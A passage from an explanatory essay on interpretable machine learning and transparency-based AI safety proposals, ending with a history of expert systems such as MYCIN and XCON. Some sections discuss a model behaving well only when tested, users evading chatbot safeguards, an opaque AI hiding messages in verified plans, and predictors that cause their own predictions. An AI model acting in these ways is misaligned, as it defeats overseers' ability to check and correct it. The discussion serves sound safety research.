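They are only partly readable, however. A person can see which throats the network matched and how it summed the matches, but the deep network underneath measures similarity using features that a person cannot read. If it matches two throats because of the lighting, the display may not reveal this.

### Objections from requirements engineering

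*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) is the most direct critique of Rudin's position. Writing for requirements engineers, who work out what software has to do, Crook and colleagues accept much of her case for high-stakes decisions, but they think some tasks depend on patterns that simple models can't capture. Rudin thinks that if a pattern matters enough for a black box to exploit it, an interpretable model might find it too. They reply that researchers tried for decades to write down useful features for images and language, without satisfying results. People easily recognize faces and understand sentences, but they can't describe the process precisely enough to program it.

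They also say that Rudin gives no independent reason to expect large Rashomon sets, or simple models inside them, in every domain. The later work on noise partly answers this objection for tabular data, but not for the domains they have in mind.

Their third objection is that a good simple model may exist but take too much effort to find. Rudin and colleagues have since reported finding a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds that is about as accurate as the black boxes, so computing time is less of a problem than it was. Skilled labor is a separate concern. Crook and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give one team time to refine a readable model and another team the same time to train an opaque model and investigate it. The manhole project did not make that comparison.

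Critics object that Rudin treats very different post-hoc methods alike. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image pass tests of whether they respond to what the network has learned, and others fail. An incomplete explanation can also be enough to expose a fault. Rudin describes a network that read chest x-rays and picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of x-ray machine. She concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

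### Choosing among equally good models

Rudin's recent work tries to turn the Rashomon effect into a practical tool. Newer programs list all the good models of a given type instead of returning just one, and users pick the model that best fits their knowledge or their standards of fairness. Rudin and three colleagues extend this work in a 2026 paper on finding Rashomon sets of short rule sets quickly, cited in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026).

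Having many good models is also a problem for the people being assessed. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) discusses how equally accurate models can make individual predictions arbitrary. A defendant might be high-risk under one model and low-risk under another. A readable model does not remove this arbitrariness, but it does let the defendant see which rule made the difference.

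### Why opaque models spread anyway

If readable models are as good as opaque ones, their absence from courts and banks needs another explanation, and Rudin puts much of the blame on incentives. A model with only three rules is hard to sell, and a simple model is easy to reverse-engineer even if its owner keeps it secret, so the seller has a reason to make the model complicated. The seller is also unaffected by the model's mistakes, even though a prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in a score. Rudin compares these sellers to the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

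Sellers can answer that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to raise except by improving what it measures. If people can raise a credit score only by becoming more creditworthy, publishing the formula does no harm.

The incentive argument explains COMPAS well, but not every case. Stockfish is free, and its developers had no secret to sell. They replaced their readable formula with a network because the network played better. Rudin also names more ordinary causes, such as researchers trained only in deep learning and the extra work that readable models take.

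Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Either rule would put pressure on the makers of recidivism scores, but developers could still deploy an opaque language model if no interpretable model matched it. Rudin and colleagues explicitly allow exceptions where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

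## The case that advanced AI must be transparent by design to be safe

Supporters of the safety argument want assurance about how a system will behave in situations nobody has tested. Unlike Rudin's case for readable models, their argument doesn't depend on how accurate those models are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this case in an essay on the ethics of AI. They wrote that if a learning algorithm relies on a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, it reached a judgment. Decision trees and Bayesian networks are "much more transparent to programmer inspection", so an auditor might be able to find the reason. Luke Muehlhauser quoted this passage in MIRI's 2013 essay on safety-critical systems and suggested that, to make future AI safer, people could invest disproportionately in transparent methods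 and in ways of making opaque methods easier to understand.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted the learned model itself to be readable. Most later proposals instead let the most capable model stay opaque and pair it with something people can inspect, such as a description of the world or a short program that checks proofs.

### What reading adds to testing

A test shows what a system does on the inputs someone tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. The paper concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. (At 95% confidence, the test only rules out rates above about three failures per million miles.) Either estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such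 cars.

AI systems also face people who search for inputs that the testers missed. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A more capable model might recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

People can reason about every possible input to a readable model without testing each one. On the breast-lesion card described earlier, a patient under 60 can score at most 4 points, so the card can never give her a risk above 66.6%. This is a proof about the card, and it doesn't show that 66.6% is the right figure for any patient. Much of the dispute over larger safety proofs is also about whether a model matches the world.

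Muehlhauser also raised doubts about the argument. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. Logical rules may also lose their advantage over Bayesian networks as systems grow. People can at least ask a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes for the probability of a particular statement, which they can't necessarily do with 100,000 logical rules.

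He also discussed formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have used it on flight controls, pacemakers and computer chips. But even in a project often cited as a major success, they applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

### Russell's well-founded AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants the whole system to be transparent. In *Community Perspective*, an interview with AI2050, the fellowship program that supports his work, he calls an AI system "well-founded" if people can rigorously understand how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do.

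Russell would build such a system largely from probabilistic programs. His slides, *Safe AI*, show a short one for catching people who open many accounts on a website so that the accounts can recommend each other. The program generates a population of people, about 95% of them honest. Each honest person gets one account, and each dishonest person typically gets around 100. When two accounts with the same owner do business, one recommends the other with a probability of 99%. Given real records, an inference engine works backwards to estimate which accounts share an owner. An investigator who thinks 99% is too high can find that line and change it.

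Russell hopes to combine many such components and derive the whole agent's behavior from the components and how they fit together. The agent would run on verified software, and the hardware would not run software that lacks a safety certificate.

The project's description, AI2050's *Stuart Russell*, calls this an "alternative bet" to deep learning. It argues that general-purpose AI must be able to reason from knowledge, as physicists did when they invented a gravitational-wave observatory without billions of earlier examples to learn from. None of the five papers listed as results presents a general-purpose system, and one is a search for signs of planning inside a chess-playing neural network. The account-fraud program shows that a small model of this kind can be readable, but no one has shown the same for a general-purpose agent.

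### Turning neural networks into verified code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to learn algorithms but generally not deploying the networks themselves. They argue that neural networks learn well because training can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, whereas a search through all possible Python programs must proceed without that information. Once a network has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary software should be able to run it just as efficiently.

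Their plan has four steps:

1. AI discovers the algorithm or knowledge needed for a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification of what the program may and may not do.
3. AI writes a program to meet the specification.
4. AI writes a proof that the program meets it.

The result is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that it meets its requirements. Secure hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.

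People therefore have to understand the specification and trust the checker, but they don't have to follow the proof or read every line of the program. The program only has to be orderly enough for a machine to prove things about it.

The hardest part is getting the learned skill out of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest asking an AI to write down what it knows, as a physicist can state the law of gravity without understanding their own brain. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the network and translate it into code. They admit that the first approach may require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability at most tasks, and that it may be too late by the time AGI exists.

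They also expect no loss of performance, which assumes the extracted program keeps everything useful in the network. If Sutton is right that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, the program may be as complicated as the network and nearly as hard to verify.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They argue from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, so a system could be safe even if nobody ever finds a proof that it is.

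### Guaranteed safe AI

Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which groups their proposals and several others into one family. Each system in the family has three components besides the AI itself:

- A **world model** predicts what would happen as a result of the AI's output.
- A **safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

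Suppose an opaque model manages a power grid and proposes a switching plan for the next hour. The world model gives the possible ranges of demand and of each power station's output. The specification requires that no line carry more than its rated load. If the verifier can prove that the chance of an overload is below one in a million, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over.

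Nobody has to understand how the opaque model came up with the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that the AI may remain uninterpretable. They want people to be able to audit the world model, though, because the proof is only as good as its predictions. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
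| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it takes human-made scientific models seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

An opaque AI might still hide something harmful in a plan that passes the check. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests having the verifier also prove that only one solution is possible. The AI could then give that solution or decline to answer, but it couldn't send a hidden message by choosing among several. Few practical problems have only one acceptable solution, so when this requirement is too strict, Ammann suggests limiting the AI's choice of solutions instead.

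Human behavior is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to AGI. They suggest listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring any plan to be safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but the safety requirement can make the system too cautious to use. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, it may never be possible to prove that a car can safely drive past.

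The British research funder ARIA backed Dalrymple's version of this program and later changed its plans.

### Cognitive emulation

The AI company Conjecture proposed building AI systems that reason more like people. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Developers would know a system's limits in advance, even if they couldn't be sure it shared human values.

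Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a later summary, describes building the system from components and using language models sparingly, for specific and predictable tasks. The usual alternative is to train one very capable model as the "brain" and give it tools. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes the ideal as a system that is good at chess for the same reasons that people are. The steps between components would be readable, but the language models inside them would remain opaque.

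Stockfish's formula of human chess concepts fell far behind its neural network, which gives some idea of how much performance a transparent design could lose. Conjecture might accept such a loss in return for a system with known limits.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge whether those limits would hold. Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023 because other developers were racing to build powerful general AI. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) later presented the company's plans under the name "cognitive software".

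### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI that predicts the world without having goals. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out a formal safety case for such an AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

The central component is the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, with an answer of 0.05. Training pushes the Predictor, Q, towards this target:

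Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement, x is the context and D is the training data. P₀ is the prior, which assigns a probability to each possible account of the world before any data arrive. The data then shift probability towards the accounts that explain them best.

Before training, software labels every record as a factual statement or a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems count as factual. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, when the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is accelerating upward, the data include only the fact that the society made the claim. The Predictor must consider possible explanations for why the society made it, including that the claim is true and that the society is mistaken. LawZero hopes that the Predictor will learn to explain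 what people write instead of imitating it, and that users will be able to ask what is true rather than what a person would say.

A predictor can also become accurate by making its predictions come true. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes, and even choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, but training never rewards it for causing them.

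The system checks each answer for potential harm before releasing it, and can refuse to answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so it returns "noprediction".

The formal rule compares this risk with the risk if the system doesn't answer. The system refuses if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For example, if the risk without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm from 1/99 to 3/7, a factor of about 42. The Predictor estimates both risks, so if it underestimated harm, it would weaken its own guardrail.

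The safety case tries to show that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

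In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares this to playing Go at random. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 10^−200. But programs trained to win at Go routinely find such moves, so rarity alone offers little protection. The argument also depends on C being small, meaning that training does not favor dangerous Predictors even by accident. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but have not measured C or R. They also specify what the sorting software must do but have not supplied a finished version.

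### Whether anyone can read the Predictor

The Predictor is a neural network. People can't read how it computes a probability, but they can read its questions and answers, the labels on its training data and the code that decides what to release.

They can sometimes also read a chain of reasoning. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over several sets of them to reach its answer. Because the statements are part of the computation, they partly meet Gao and colleagues' test for intrinsic interpretability. But the reason for each probability stays hidden in the network, and the Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer.

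Dalrymple and colleagues put Bengio's earlier plans at Level 2 on their scale of world models. The 2026 Predictor seems closer to Level 1 when it answers directly, because it doesn't have to write out a causal model that people could audit. Its safety depends more on how LawZero trains it than on people inspecting it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, says the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The safety case covers only the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

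### Proofs about a model and events in the world

Andrew Dickson wrote one of the two main critiques of formal verification for AI safety that Ammann answers. He argues that any proof will cover only a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. For example, engineers who verified software for the Perseverance lander proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the spacecraft would land on Mars, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program.

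Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the proof can account for the model's uncertainty. If the world model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps should stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000, but only about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The formula is useful, but establishing ε takes evidence from outside the proof.

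Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks only for a measurable limit on risk. That is a fair defense of Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro promise more. They write that no malicious user could coax an AI into doing something it provably cannot do. This is true only to the extent that the specification and the hardware model match reality.

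Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. Ammann applies this idea to DNA synthesis machines, which Dickson doubts anyone could make provably safe. Scientists could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole human body. They could model each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any of them can help the virus through the cell's membrane. The check would also block some useful gene therapies.

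This is much easier than simulating a body, but it still requires reliable predictions for every pair of proteins. It also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin would need a different check. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues make the more general reply that if an AI is capable enough to carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But this only shows that the AI could have such a model, perhaps in a form that no one can read. The safety proofs they want need a world model that people can audit.

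Ammann says the approach suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids, supply chains and software, but concedes that it is a poor fit for chatbots. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a safely vague model of human psychology, since Ammann wants the approach to contain AI that might exploit it. Ammann responds to worries about scope by arguing that many narrow applications, starting with critical infrastructure, could add up to broad protection. That would make the world more resilient to dangerous AI but would not make a general-purpose assistant safe.

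### Defining harm

A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

Ammann replies that a specification doesn't have to define harm in general. Engineers can prohibit certain conditions, such as an overloaded power line, and leave everything else open. They can also require the AI to stay in states from which a simpler backup controller could recover. AI tools could search for gaps by generating cases that satisfy the specification but would surprise the people who wrote it.

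This works best where engineers already know what failure looks like. For anything broader, developers may have to use ordinary language, as in Scientist AI, where designers describe harmful events in words and the Predictor estimates their probability. When a black-box system interprets such descriptions, people can read the wording but can't inspect the interpretation. Dalrymple and colleagues rate this kind of specification only Level 2 on their scale from 0 to 7.

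### Finding out what a model believes

A chatbot could instead follow the rule that it must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Someone would then have to find out what it believes. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. Suppose a model learns from expert judgments about which chemical recipes are dangerous. It might learn to report what is dangerous, or to report what an expert would say. Both fit the training data as long as the experts are right, but they lead to different answers when a recipe fools the experts.

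Bengio's answer is to use the two kinds of label. Users phrase the question as a factual statement, which the Predictor has learned to distinguish from a record of someone's opinion. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor's answers may omit something it has learned, but its confident answers will be right. A guardrail can therefore block any action unless the Predictor is confident that it is safe.

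This guarantee holds only in the limit, and nobody can say in advance how much data or computation is enough. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said the Predictor's statements could drift from their ordinary meaning. He suggested testing for this by comparing the Predictor with a normal language model, which would mean checking one opaque model against another.

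Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem. The network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, or contain a hidden process that steers its answers. They argue that such a process would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, and their bound makes such a pattern unlikely. So if people can't read the Predictor, they have to rely on the assumption that C and R are small.

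### What each proposal needs to be transparent

| Proposal | What has to be transparent | What may stay opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky's preference | The learned model | Nothing |
| Well-founded AI (Russell) | The whole agent, including its knowledge and goals | Nothing, in principle |
| Provably safe systems (Tegmark and Omohundro) | The specification and the proof checker, plus code that a machine can verify | The networks that discover algorithms and write code and proofs |
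| Guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) | The specification, the proof and, ideally, the world model | The AI that proposes actions |
| Cognitive emulation (Conjecture) | The reasoning steps that connect the components | Language models that do narrow tasks |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Data labels, questions, answers, release code and any Explainer statements | The Predictor's internal computation |

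## Why expert systems were abandoned

Expert systems were the first transparent AI technology that companies sold widely. Sutton's argument implies that they would succeed early and then stall as their rules piled up. But two of the best-known systems, MYCIN in medicine and XCON in manufacturing, were still giving good advice when their makers retired MYCIN and began to rewrite XCON.

### How a rule base reaches a conclusion

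An expert system stores its knowledge as facts and if-then rules, separate from the program that reasons with them. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on meningitis and blood infections, had about 450 rules and 1,000 facts in tables. According to one rule, if an organism is round and gram-negative (it does not hold a certain laboratory stain), there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*.

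MYCIN uses backward chaining. It starts from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and looks for rules that could achieve it. If MYCIN can't yet evaluate one of a rule's conditions, that condition becomes a new goal with rules of its own. When no rule can supply the answer, MYCIN prompts the doctor for it.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the conditions support or count against the conclusion. When two rules with positive factors X and Y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as follows:

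X + Y × (1 − X)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* with a factor of 0.6, based on a laboratory result, and a second supports it with a factor of 0.4, based on the patient's history. The first rule covers 0.6 of the distance to certainty. The second covers 0.4 of the remaining 0.4, which adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, for a total of 0.76. The total is the same in either order. If a third rule counted against *E. coli* with a factor of −0.5, a separate formula for conflicting evidence would reduce the total to (0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52.

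MYCIN's certainty factors are not probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in a 1984 book about the project, explains that experts also raised a factor when an organism was dangerous to miss. They gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors contradicted the formulas for combining them.

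But MYCIN's advice hardly depended on the exact numbers. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded more and more coarsely. When they rounded every positive factor to 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three, because one drug often covers several organisms.

A doctor using MYCIN could answer any of its questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey et al., 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in the hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints the rule it is working on. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient also caught the infection outside the hospital, there is evidence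 of strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the rule that needs the family to identify the organism.

HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor types HOW about the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 27. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. These explanations come from the same rules MYCIN uses for its advice, so editing a rule could change both.

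### MYCIN against nine human prescribers

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with people on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the cause. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received as a ninth human prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing that some came from a computer.

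| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
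| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows it was about as good as the specialists, not better. The scores are low partly because the evaluators disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four rated it unacceptable. The test was also easier than real practice in one respect, because someone had already examined the patients and decided what belonged in the summaries.

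Still, this was a hard task, and MYCIN's readable rules came at no visible cost in accuracy.

### Retired without a trial on the wards

The team had always intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but it retired the medical rules in 1978 without doing so. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, gives the reasons. Most doctors would rather have phoned a specialist. A consultation required them to type 50 or 60 answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building, and they could not volunteer an important fact before MYCIN asked for it.

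MYCIN also ran only on expensive research computers that hospitals didn't have. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the team could find money only for the AI research, and by 1977 its medical collaborators were leaving the project. The doctors the team saw every day worked at a teaching hospital and did not want help prescribing antibiotics. The researchers had assumed that the world would adopt a good enough program, which they later called naive.

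None of these reasons involves a more accurate opaque system. Transparency probably helped MYCIN's chances, since the team's survey found that doctors would not accept advice from a program that couldn't explain itself. MYCIN's narrow scope was a more serious weakness. It was useful only when a doctor already suspected meningitis or a blood infection, and the team concluded that a tool for so few diseases would not be worth its cost.

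### XCON and the labor of maintaining rules

XCON did reach its users. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose computer parts from a long catalog, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Human editors checked the orders, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began XCON in 1979. It checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where every part should go in the cabinets. By 1986, according to commonly cited figures, it was 95% to 98% accurate and saved DEC about $25 million a year.

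XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, writing from inside the company, reports that DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train maintainers.

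*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is around 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

This partly fits Sutton's prediction, since the growing rule base became a burden. But much of the work came from DEC's changing products, and a learned model would have had to keep up with them too. Rules even have an advantage here, because an engineer can write one for a new disk drive before anyone has ordered it, while a model that learns from past orders has no data on that drive yet.

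MYCIN's developers called turning experts' knowledge into rules the critical bottleneck. Experts were good at criticizing rules when they saw them fail on a particular case, but few could write good ones unaided, so a programmer had to translate their knowledge into rules. When experts used different concepts, the team had no method for reaching a consensus and put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. The team also considered having a program read journal articles, but simplifying the articles for the program seemed to be as much work as writing the rules.

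The rules interacted in practice, although they were supposed to be independent so that anyone could add one without studying the rest. In 1976, Victor Yu was giving many meningitis rules certainty factors of 0.05 or 0.1. MYCIN ignored any conclusion whose total was 0.2 or less, so these rules mattered only in combination. Yu's colleagues argued by email about whether an expert could set the numbers without thinking of all the combinations. Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the system worse.

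### Brittleness and Cyc

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could fail badly on anything their developers had not anticipated. MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. But when the computer scientist John McCarthy entered a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, as coming from a male patient, the program accepted it because no one had thought to write a rule connecting amniotic fluid to the patient's sex.

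Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the longest test of whether expert systems just needed more rules. Lenat thought they were brittle because they lacked common sense, the many facts that people never write down because everyone knows them. He planned for Cyc's staff to enter these facts by hand, in formal logic, until the program could learn the rest from text. An early estimate was that this would take about 250,000 rules.

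By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of rules and facts, after well over a thousand person-years of work. It had some commercial uses, but it had never begun to learn from ordinary text in the way Lenat hoped. In one well-known failure, Cyc processed a story about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Its rules included the fact that people have no electrical parts, but it treated the razor as part of Fred, so it generated a question about whether he was still a person while shaving.

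People could follow the reasoning behind that question and fix the mistake, as transparency is supposed to allow. But each repair fixed only one gap, and nobody could tell how many were left. Cyc is strong evidence against entering common sense by hand, but weaker evidence about how well a large set of readable rules can perform, because the company behind it published few results that outsiders could check.

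### What MYCIN's rules left out

Clancey found a different problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule prohibits prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the child's teeth. The rule contains none of this, so MYCIN could never give it as a reason. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what every word of the rule meant but still did not understand why it was correct.

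The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. If tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a child's life, a doctor who knew that the drug can stain children's teeth would use it anyway. A program that had only the rule could not weigh that harm against the child's death.

The rules also left the strategy of diagnosis implicit. With some rules, MYCIN asked for the patient's age before asking about alcoholism because young children are unlikely to be alcoholics, but only the order of the conditions reflected that reasoning. Yet MYCIN tried the rules for a goal simply in the order people had entered them, so a student who wondered why it tested one possibility before another might be looking for a reason that didn't exist.

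In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Clancey reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. The MYCIN team declined requests to publish the rules for doctors and students because the rules were "not readable as text".

MYCIN was transparent in that anyone could trace how it reached a conclusion, but the trace did not show whether the conclusion was medically sound. Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a later version that stated the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. This made the system easier to understand, but its developers had to write even more by hand.

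Experts may not be able to give all the reasons for the rules they follow. Clancey noticed that doctors asked to justify their rules often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. A readable model built from those rules will be missing the same reasons.

### DXplain against language models

DXplain, a diagnostic program that Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, is still in use. It has profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 possible findings, with weights for how they relate. A user enters a patient's findings, and DXplain ranks the diseases that could explain them. Clicking on a disease shows which findings support it.

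*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested DXplain against ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. The cases were unpublished, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each system produced 25 possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the right one was among them.

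| System | Correct diagnosis listed, without lab results | Correct diagnosis listed, with lab results | In the top five, with lab results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 14 (39%) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers came from the laboratory that built DXplain. DXplain also had human help, since three doctors marked the findings in each case and two of the researchers then translated them into its vocabulary. The language models read the case as written.

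Because DXplain was transparent, researchers could trace two of its failures to specific errors and correct them directly. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, DXplain had counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the correct diagnosis. In another case, the disease's profile lacked a laboratory finding. The researchers had no comparable way to find out why ChatGPT-4 missed a diagnosis.

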